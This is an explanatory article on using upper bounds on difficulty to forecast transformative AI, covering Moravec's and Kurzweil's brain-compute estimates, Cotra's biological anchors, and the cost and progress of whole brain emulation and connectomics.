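# Upper bounds on the difficulty of AI as a way to forecast its arrival

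## What an upper bound on difficulty is, and how it becomes a date

An upper bound on difficulty is a limit on how much effort a goal can require. Any known way of reaching the goal sets one, because the easiest way cannot take more effort than the known way. For example, a lock with a three-digit code has 1,000 possible codes, so a thief who tries them in order from 000 will open it within 1,000 tries. At two seconds a try, that takes at most 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The thief may need far less time. The code could be 007, which comes up on the eighth try. Or each dial might give slightly when it reaches the right digit, so that the thief can test the dials one at a time. With ten positions on each of three dials, that takes at most 30 tries, or one minute.

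An upper-bound construction is a described method that would reach a goal with a stated amount of work. Trying all 1,000 codes on a lock is an example. The margin is the work a published construction requires divided by the work required by the method that first succeeds. If a thief opens the lock in 30 tries by feeling for the right digits, the margin is 1,000 divided by 30, or about 33. Nobody can calculate a margin in advance, because it depends on a method that nobody has found yet.

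Some forecasters apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence. They describe a way of building a very capable AI that would probably work if someone spent enough on it, estimate the cost, and ask when someone could afford it.

### Transformative AI

Most of these forecasts try to predict when transformative AI will arrive. In a 2016 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined this as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which an AI could pass in any of three ways. It could perform every necessary function of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a change. It could do the work that, in 2016, made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or it could itself be the technology that drives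 the change, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons. An AI could pass this test while lacking many human abilities, so the term is broader than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

Readers of the definition tended to imagine too small a change. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The definition is still loose, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be.

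The loose definition probably does little harm to upper bounds, since many of them estimate what it would take to match the human brain, and that does not depend on the exact definition. In its 2022 summary of Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the best-known forecast of this kind, the research group Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would probably have used the same biological estimates under a somewhat different definition.

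As of December 2026, AI has not caused a change of that size, but the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February they were only approaching that length, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

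### Existence proofs and soft upper bounds

The human brain is an existence proof of general intelligence. It shows that general intelligence is possible, but not how to build it. People sometimes treat an existence proof as an upper bound on difficulty. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that evolution puts an upper bound on how hard reasoning algorithms can be to discover, since mutation and selection alone discovered them. One commenter replied that this shows the discovery is possible, not that it is easy.

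The two positions are compatible. Evolution's success gives an upper bound on the difficulty of AI once someone describes how to repeat it and estimates the resources required, which may be enormous.

The bound on the lock is close to certain because it depends on only a few facts, such as that the mechanism does not jam after ten wrong codes. No one has yet carried out the proposed methods for building AI, so their bounds are soft. A soft upper bound is probable at best, because it holds only if the method works and the forecaster has counted the main resources it needs. Epoch AI calls the plan of training one giant model a soft upper bound because it considers the approach unusually brute-force and thinks AI could well arrive by a less demanding one.

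### The four steps of a forecast

Most of the constructions measure difficulty in computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. These numbers are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The V100, a graphics chip of that period, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000, according to Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). At full speed, one V100 would take 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to train GPT-3, and a thousand would take 12 days.

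To reach a date, a forecaster has to name a method, show that it would work, estimate its cost, and project when someone will be able to afford it and will pay for it. A mistake at each step affects the date differently.

Mistakes in naming the method matter least. If the description is too vague to estimate what the method requires, the forecaster has at most an existence proof and cannot derive a date. If the forecaster overlooks an easier method, the date still holds as an upper bound but is later than it had to be.

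The most contested question is whether the method would work. If it wouldn't, the calculation sets no limit on how late AI could come, though AI might still come early by another route. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised this objection in a dialogue that Karnofsky quotes at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's design, enlarged to the scale of a brain and trained by the methods of the time, would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design was a strong contender, given decades of further innovation.

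The evidence so far favors Karnofsky. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that the regular relation between computation and performance had mostly held by early 2026. Yudkowsky's guess was bad, but he is still right about the more general point that a forecast of how much computation people will be able to buy does not predict what they will get for it.

If a forecaster overestimates the resources needed, the bound is loose but still true. If the forecaster leaves something out, the resulting date is too early. Upper bounds appeal to researchers partly because, as Carlsmith remarks, it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is strictly required.

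The danger is that a count of operations leaves out other requirements. Carlsmith describes how Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its connections, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, mentions that training also requires researchers, experiments, and above all some way for an AI to attempt the task that matters a huge number of times. That might be prohibitively difficult to set up for a task like running a scientific project.

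The last step converts the compute requirement into a year. The year depends on three trends: computation gets cheaper, developers become willing to spend more, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Forecasters often combine the three as effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since 2020, then 10²⁴ FLOP today counts as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 terms. In an interactive forecasting model, Epoch AI calls the unadjusted figure "physical FLOP".

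Suppose that a method requires R operations with the algorithms of the reference year, that the largest project today can afford E in effective compute, and that effective compute grows by a factor g each year. The method then becomes affordable after

T = log(R / E) / log(g) years.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites Epoch figures showing that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year and that algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient each year, a combined factor of about 10.7. If the gap between R and E is six orders of magnitude, growth in compute alone would close it in about 11 years, and both together would close it in about six.

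Under this formula, errors in the growth rate matter more than errors in the estimate of how much compute the method needs. At the combined rate, a tenfold error in the compute estimate moves the date by only about one year, while an error in the growth rate stretches or shrinks the whole wait. Cotra put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, but the later figure was 200%. This difference was the largest single reason her careful forecast was roughly twenty years too late.

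The date also depends on someone choosing to pay for the project once they can afford it. Cotra argues that once a particular route is affordable, somebody plausibly develops transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route". This is a claim about motives and institutions, and it could fail if regulation forbade the project or if no one with enough money wanted it. The date would then move later, even if the arithmetic were correct.

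### Running cost, creation cost and calendar time

A bound on the computation needed to run a mind does not limit how much is needed to create one. Carlsmith illustrates the gap with ResNet-152, an image recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. We might therefore have a computer as powerful as a brain but lack the software to run a mind on it. The exception is a method that gets the software some other way, such as from a detailed enough scan of a particular person's brain.

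The brain does put an upper bound on the computation needed to run an AI, at least for someone who knows how to do what the brain does. The bound may be very loose if the only known way is to copy the brain's parts. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives two examples. A laptop can multiply numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which is slower by orders of magnitude. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to emulate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, although rougher emulators had worked well on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

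To get from the compute needed to run a mind to the compute needed to create one, forecasters must also assume how much training it needs, and the evidence on that conflicts. According to the same post, the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from language models, and the post offers no good explanation for the gap. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how much computation a brain does per second and still disagree by a factor of ten million about how much compute it would take to train its equal.

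Calendar time also depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. Suppose the thief has nine helpers and ten identical locks with the same code. Together they still need at most 1,000 tries, but they finish within 200 seconds. With only one lock, no number of helpers would speed up the search. Training has the same limitation wherever one stage must wait for the result of another. Cotra notes that a network learning from tasks whose outcomes take very long to judge would have to run thousands of times per second, whereas 0.1 to 10 runs per second would match human speed. Otherwise training would take too long, even for a developer who could pay for every operation. Data centers also take years to build.

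### What kind of date a bound gives

A sound upper bound supports the claim that transformative AI will arrive by a certain year if the method works, the cost estimate is complete, the trends continue and someone pays for it. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* reaches such a claim by assuming that compute is the main bottleneck and that AI laboratories will not be much less efficient than nature at turning compute into intelligence. Under these assumptions, human-level AI becomes possible by the time laboratories can use about as much compute as nature used to produce a human brain, or earlier if they are more efficient.

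The year in that statement is an upper bound rather than a best guess, just as 33 minutes is the longest the lock could take. A thief who tries the codes in order, with no idea which is right, will need about 17 minutes on average. AI could likewise arrive before that year, since there may be a cheaper method that is already affordable but that no one has thought of yet. Karnofsky describes Cotra's method as bounding the date, not pinpointing it.

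In practice, forecasters do not always separate upper bounds cleanly from central estimates. Cotra reasoned that her probabilities should be too low because they covered only one route among many, but she also saw distortions that could make them too high, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. She expected it to be too optimistic about years as near as 2025, when data, testing or regulation might delay a project that could afford the compute, and too pessimistic about years like 2075, by which time someone would probably have found a different path. A soft bound is therefore most trustworthy for distant dates, which leave time to deal with whatever the cost estimate omitted. Forecasters need a further rule to spread probability over the years before the bound, such as the log-uniform rule, which gives equal weight to each order of magnitude between what has failed and what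 should suffice.

The main constructions forecasters have proposed for AI are matching the brain's computing power, copying a particular brain from a scan, repeating evolution on computers, searching blindly through all possible programs, training a network on a scale set by biology, and training a network until its text is indistinguishable from a person's.

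## Moravec, Kurzweil and the computing power of the brain

The simplest way to set such an upper bound is to compare computers with the brain. A forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then asks when such a computer will be affordable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

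Moravec had believed since the early 1970s that AI mainly lacked computing power. His laboratory's computer was far too slow to judge depth from camera images in real time, so he concluded that it was even further from being able to do the work of a whole nervous system. His view was unorthodox. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

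Moravec first estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second, a million times the speed of the computers AI researchers were using. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could close the gap in about ten years. Later in the decade, his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* proposed a way to reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Nobody started such a project, and he redid the calculation more carefully for *Mind Children*.

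### From the retina to the whole brain

He began with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the arithmetic. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images per second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer doing the retina's job needs

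10⁶ patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the brain. In 1988 he did this by number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. In 1998 he used volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which raised the estimate to 10¹⁴.

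Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step. The 1998 paper puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, and scaling by that ratio of 1,000 would lower the total to 10¹². Anders Sandberg objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina is a highly optimized, regular structure and may be a poor guide to the dense network of the cortex. He counted the signals that pass between groups of cortical neurons and got about 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so volume is a better guide than the number of cells. He conceded that the retina might do either more or less computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain.

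Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* estimated 10¹² to 10¹⁴ and noted the good agreement with Moravec. But Merkle, like Moravec, scaled up from the retina, so their agreement is little evidence that this is a sound way to measure a brain.

### The other estimates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021).

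Carlsmith's 2020 review compared four ways of making such estimates. Moravec used what Carlsmith calls the functional method, which takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do and scales up the program's computing power to the whole brain. The mechanistic method estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's workings closely enough to reproduce its performance, and gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The limit method combines the brain's energy use with the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information, which suggests a ceiling of around 10²¹ FLOP/s. The communication method uses the amount of information that the brain's parts can send one another.

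In a shorter account, *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith concluded that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

### When computers reached these speeds

Nvidia's B200, a chip widely used in AI data centers in 2026, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is 200 times Moravec's 1988 figure, 20 times his 1998 figure and twice Carlsmith's central estimate, but about a tenth of Kurzweil's. The table lists a supercomputer and a single chip that reached each speed. The chip speeds are peak figures for 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the arithmetic supercomputers normally use.

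| Estimate | Operations per second | Supercomputer | Single chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Earth Simulator, 2002 | Nvidia P100, 2016 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | Nvidia V100, 2017 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, 2008 | Nvidia H100, 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Tianhe-2, 2013 | B200 reaches about a tenth |

Moravec's *Mind Children* also projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. By 2004, a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech had passed that speed for about $6 million. The V100 also met the $1,000 target early, supplying about 10¹³ FLOP/s for each $1,000 of its price.

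The 1998 paper projected that cheap machines would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s. AI programs at the time typically ran at about 500 million instructions per second, so they needed a 200,000-fold increase, or nearly 18 doublings. That would take about 18 years at the pace of the late 1990s, when speeds were doubling every year, and about 26 years at the pace of the 1980s. By 2023 a gaming graphics card costing around $1,000 could perform roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which was about 1/200 of Kurzweil's target for that year.

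### What date Moravec gave for AI

*Mind Children* predicted that a supercomputer powerful enough for human-level AI would exist by about 2010. People often describe the book as predicting human-level AI itself by then, partly because of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a fictional dialogue in which Moravec makes that prediction. Moravec also invited this reading by arguing that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

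Moravec expected most researchers to get that hardware much later. He asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available for less. He therefore looked to the date when a sufficient computer would cost about $1,000. Here he overlooked how cheaply people can copy software, although he noted in the same paper that each customer's copy of a trained program is "born" fully educated. AI companies now spend far more than twenty million dollars to train a model because they can run it for millions of customers.

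Moravec's explicit dates for machines that think like people were later than 2010. Moravec (1991) predicted in *The Universal Robot* that robots would reason like humans in 2030–2040, and in his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* he expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

### The missing program

None of these figures is a complete upper bound on the difficulty of AI, because they cover only the computation needed to run a mind and leave out the resources needed to find the program.

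Moravec's estimate also assumes a very good program. Dividing 10¹⁴ instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron only 1,000 per second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind "very efficient programs" that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, as an edge detector does for part of the retina, but nobody had such programs for most of the brain.

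Moravec's essay *Ripples and Puddles* describes the tradeoff. Simulating every neuron would take more computation, perhaps much more, than imitating larger parts of the brain with a single program, but researchers would not have to discover efficient algorithms for what the neurons do. He allowed that devising the most efficient programs "might be superhumanly difficult". The low figure of 10¹⁴ therefore depends on researchers finding efficient programs, and it does not measure how hard that would be.

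Moravec did have a plan for finding the program. He expected companies to build commercial robots that acquired the abilities of reptiles, then mammals, then primates and finally people. He also expected training to take a lot of computation. His 1998 paper suggests that supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in each robot, would process the training data and copy the results into the robots. For a robot with a computer as powerful as a human brain, that means 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ over a year. This is about ten times the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Moravec did not make this calculation or include the computation for training in his forecast.

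Moravec's best examples of progress following hardware came from chess, image analysis and speech recognition. In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on computing power. These researchers worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster computers might not help much there.

Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers start with computers that run 100 million instructions per second, and the cost of computing halves every year. Their computers reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second after 20 years. If their employer keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million supercomputer, they reach that speed after 14 years. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model still needed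 figures for the number of trials, the cost of each, and how the rate of trials depends on the number of researchers. Without those figures, the model gives a date only for the hardware, and treating it as a date for AI means assuming that the program will be ready at the same time.

Developers eventually got much of the missing knowledge by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. This suggests that Moravec was closer to the truth than Hanson's researchers about the value of computing power, but he did not foresee the method. In 1991 he had listed neural nets among the well-publicized fads of the previous decade. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about a recent interview with Moravec, reports that he admitted he had expected modular programs with hand-coded functions.

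### Can engineers match evolution?

Moravec could defend the forecast without knowing the program in advance. Evolution produced human intelligence from a brain's worth of computation without foresight, whereas engineers can plan and copy what works. Yudkowsky rejects forecasts based on biological comparisons, but he states this defense well in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*: engineers should probably manage with no more than "one or two orders of magnitude of extra overhead". If so, a computer with 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations per second would be enough, and the forecast would be only a decade or so too early at the rates of progress Moravec expected.

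Moravec argued that the search for the program must be feasible because evolution found intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including failures, and engineers had already repeated much of that work. But 10¹⁸ is a very large number, and he did not estimate how many experiments remained.

Yudkowsky replies that the defense should work for simpler animals too. If engineers need only slightly more computation than evolution, he argues, supercomputers should long since have matched the agility and vision of spiders, and they had not. Moravec's own forecasts provide a similar test. In 1999 he expected that by 2010 human-sized robots with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard would be able to dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He put a lizard's brain at about 10¹⁰ operations per second. An ordinary desktop computer could supply that by 2010, but the general-purpose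 household robots did not appear.

This is strong evidence against the idea that capable programs soon follow sufficient hardware. It is weaker evidence about how much computation engineers need, because a robot also needs good sensors, motors and hands, and few companies were trying to build one with a lizard's abilities. The overhead may also vary by task. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) points out that language models now write, code and reason well while robots remain clumsy, the reverse of the order Moravec expected.

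### How good was the forecast?

Moravec's hardware projection was very good, especially for one that extended more than thirty years ahead. His 2010 date for human-level AI was too early, and his hopes from the 1970s were much too early. In both cases he assumed that the software would follow once the hardware existed.

Karnofsky compares the forecast with what he takes to be the common view in 1988, that human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he calls a 1988 prediction of 2010–2020 impressive for a technology that nobody knew how to build, even though his own median date for transformative AI was around 2060 when he wrote this. The comparison is fair, since Moravec reports that ten years after *Mind Children* many experienced AI researchers still scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within a few decades and found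 a few centuries more believable. Given what AI could do by December 2026, Moravec was much closer than they were.

Karnofsky's praise applies more strongly to the dates Moravec published in the 1990s. The period he gave in 1991 for robots that reason like humans does not begin until 2030, and in the 2026 interview he said AI was still broadly on track.

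## Whole brain emulation as a bound

Moravec could estimate the size of the computer, but he had no reliable way to get the program. Whole brain emulation would get it by copying a person's brain. Researchers would scan one human brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how each part behaves, and run the result as a computer model. If the copy were faithful enough, it would reason and learn much as the original person did. This is the most complete of the upper-bound constructions because it describes a source for both the hardware and the software without needing a theory of intelligence.

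In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom turned the idea into an engineering roadmap after a workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing. They argue that builders need to know how a piece of cortex is structured and how its parts respond to signals, but not why it has that structure. Similarly, a programmer who emulates a Super Nintendo needs to know how its processor works, but not how to play the games. Builders would still need some higher-level understanding to decide which data to collect and to check that the model works.

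An emulation reproduces a brain's inner workings as well as its behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer.

### How much detail an emulation needs

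Whole brain emulation depends on an assumption called scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the finer workings of the brain stop affecting the larger ones. Computers have this property, so engineers can predict what a program will do without tracking the electric currents in the chip. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. If brains lack it too, emulation is infeasible and sets no bound on the difficulty of AI.

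If scale separation holds, the computation needed depends on where the cutoff lies. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics, and estimated the computation for eight of them. The dates in the table are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human brain in real time. One column extends the price trend for supercomputers, and the other extends the slower trend for ordinary computers.

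| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
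| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

A project with $1 billion could reach each level 11 years sooner on the supercomputer trend, or 19 years sooner on the other trend. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, emulating a human brain should be possible before 2050, and emulating simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

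Prices have since fallen at a rate between the two trends. Around 2019, $1 million would have bought about 100 of Nvidia's V100 chips, with a combined peak speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This speed was a hundredth of that projected from the supercomputer trend but about 40 times that projected from the other trend.

A model at a coarser level needs less computation, but researchers have to understand more about what each part does, which is the tradeoff Moravec described.

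### Sandberg's model of the date

The roadmap's dates cover only the hardware. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) adds scanning and neuroscience, and generates 100,000 random scenarios. In each one, emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

For the hardware, Sandberg randomly drew a level of detail, centered near level 5, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He then used growth curves that eventually level off to find the year when that budget would buy enough computation. In his model, serious work on scanning began at a random time within 30 years and typically took about ten years. The neuroscience needed to interpret the scans started at the same time, but he made its duration much more uncertain.

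Among the scenarios in which emulation arrived, the median arrival date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% were before 2040. Hardware was the last step to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These results are sensitive to the inputs. Computers never became powerful enough in 20% of scenarios, and that share rose to 51% when Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, although the median date for the successful scenarios moved earlier, to 2059. He describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

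Sandberg also assumed that the problem of interpreting scans has a solution, so his dates give an upper bound only if it does. He set no budget limit on scanning, which matters for the bound because scanning now looks like one of the most expensive parts of the project.

The first emulation might not be transformative. In Sandberg's model, when hardware is the last step, running one emulation costs between $1 million and $1 billion. He thinks emulations would start to compete with human workers at about $1 million. If the first one cost $1 billion to run, computing would have to become a thousand times cheaper before emulations could compete, which would take another 11 years even on the roadmap's faster trend.

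### Scanning

To map a brain's connections, researchers chemically preserve it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its errors, a step called proofreading. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.

The table shows the state of the field in 2025, according to the review by Zanichelli and colleagues and its companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

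| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several animals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Small local samples |

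In September 2026 Google and Janelia, an American research institute, published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with more than 166,000 neurons. It is the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the original worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. But mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than those of a young fish, so the mouse is a better starting point for estimating the human cost.

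In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated the cost and duration of mapping a mouse connectome. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports estimates of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years. Wellcome's summary, *Scaling up connectomics*, puts manual proofreading at about 100,000 person-years. That comes to roughly three hours per neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports a similar figure for a sample of human cortex, where experts spent 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected.

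E11 Bio (2024), an organization developing a way to automate proofreading, adds about $800 million from the same Wellcome report for aligning the images and tracing the neurons. Scaling these figures up gives a rough cost for a human brain, which has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain and 1,200 times as many neurons.

| Step | Mouse | Scaled by | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $0.2–0.3 billion | Volume | $0.6–0.9 trillion |
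| Alignment and tracing | $0.8 billion | Volume | $2.4 trillion |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | Neurons | $8.6–26 trillion |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | $12–29 trillion |

No one would pay this, but most of the total is proofreading, which AI has improved more than any other step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing software has cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more, bringing the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. If that held for a whole human brain, the total would fall to around $4 trillion. So far, they think the software makes complete maps of cubic-millimeter samples affordable.

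Imaging could get cheaper too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an optimized set-up could image a human brain for roughly $4 billion. If tracing and proofreading cost about as much as imaging, the map might cost around $10 billion, but nobody has shown that they can be done that cheaply. The estimates therefore differ by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on how much of the work machines can do.

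A $10 billion human connectome would cost about 12 cents per neuron, over 800 times less than the zebrafish connectome. The cost per neuron previously fell 165-fold in about 40 years. At that pace, an 800-fold fall would take about 50 years and end in the 2070s. AI may speed this up considerably. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) think that mouse connectomes could soon be within reach but that human ones are more distant.

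### From wiring to function

As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a wiring diagram of a brain gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each neuron. A model that emulates the brain needs values for all of these.

The worm C. elegans has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years, but no one has produced a model that reproduces everything it does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also influence one another with chemicals released outside their connections.

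Recordings of a living brain can supply some of the missing values, but this requires a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on activity from 284 worms and could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, based on how accuracy improved with more data, that predictions about nine times as long as the baseline would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

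Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. The shortage is worst for large brains. Researchers can take years to scan a dead brain, but they must record a living one while it works, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The review therefore recommends learning how structure determines function in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and then applying those rules to scans of mammal brains. Expansion microscopy could help because it swells the tissue enough for an ordinary light microscope to show fine detail, and it preserves proteins that indicate what each connection does.

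Rules learned from flies may not work for people. Mineault notes that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring drives much of the fly's behavior, while learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. The strengths of individual connections may therefore matter more in a human brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of a particular individual from one that has only the general abilities and learning capacity of a human being. The second kind would be enough to bound the difficulty of AI, even if it had lost the original person's memories and had to be educated again.

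### What the running models have reproduced

The best-known worm model is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011. It can produce basic crawling, but its simulated nervous system drives the body without receiving sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added this feedback, so its simulated worm can sense a chemical and zigzag toward it. BAAIWorm includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its developers adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings. The model does not reproduce the worm's other behaviors, such as learning to avoid harmful chemicals.

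The strongest evidence that wiring determines function comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of more than 125,000 neurons from a fly connectome. Every neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. The strength of each connection depends on how many synapses it has (the points where one neuron signals to another) and on whether the signalling neuron excites or inhibits its targets. The team took all the other values from earlier work and tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

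When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 run out of 100. They then tested the model's predictions in living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 types also did.

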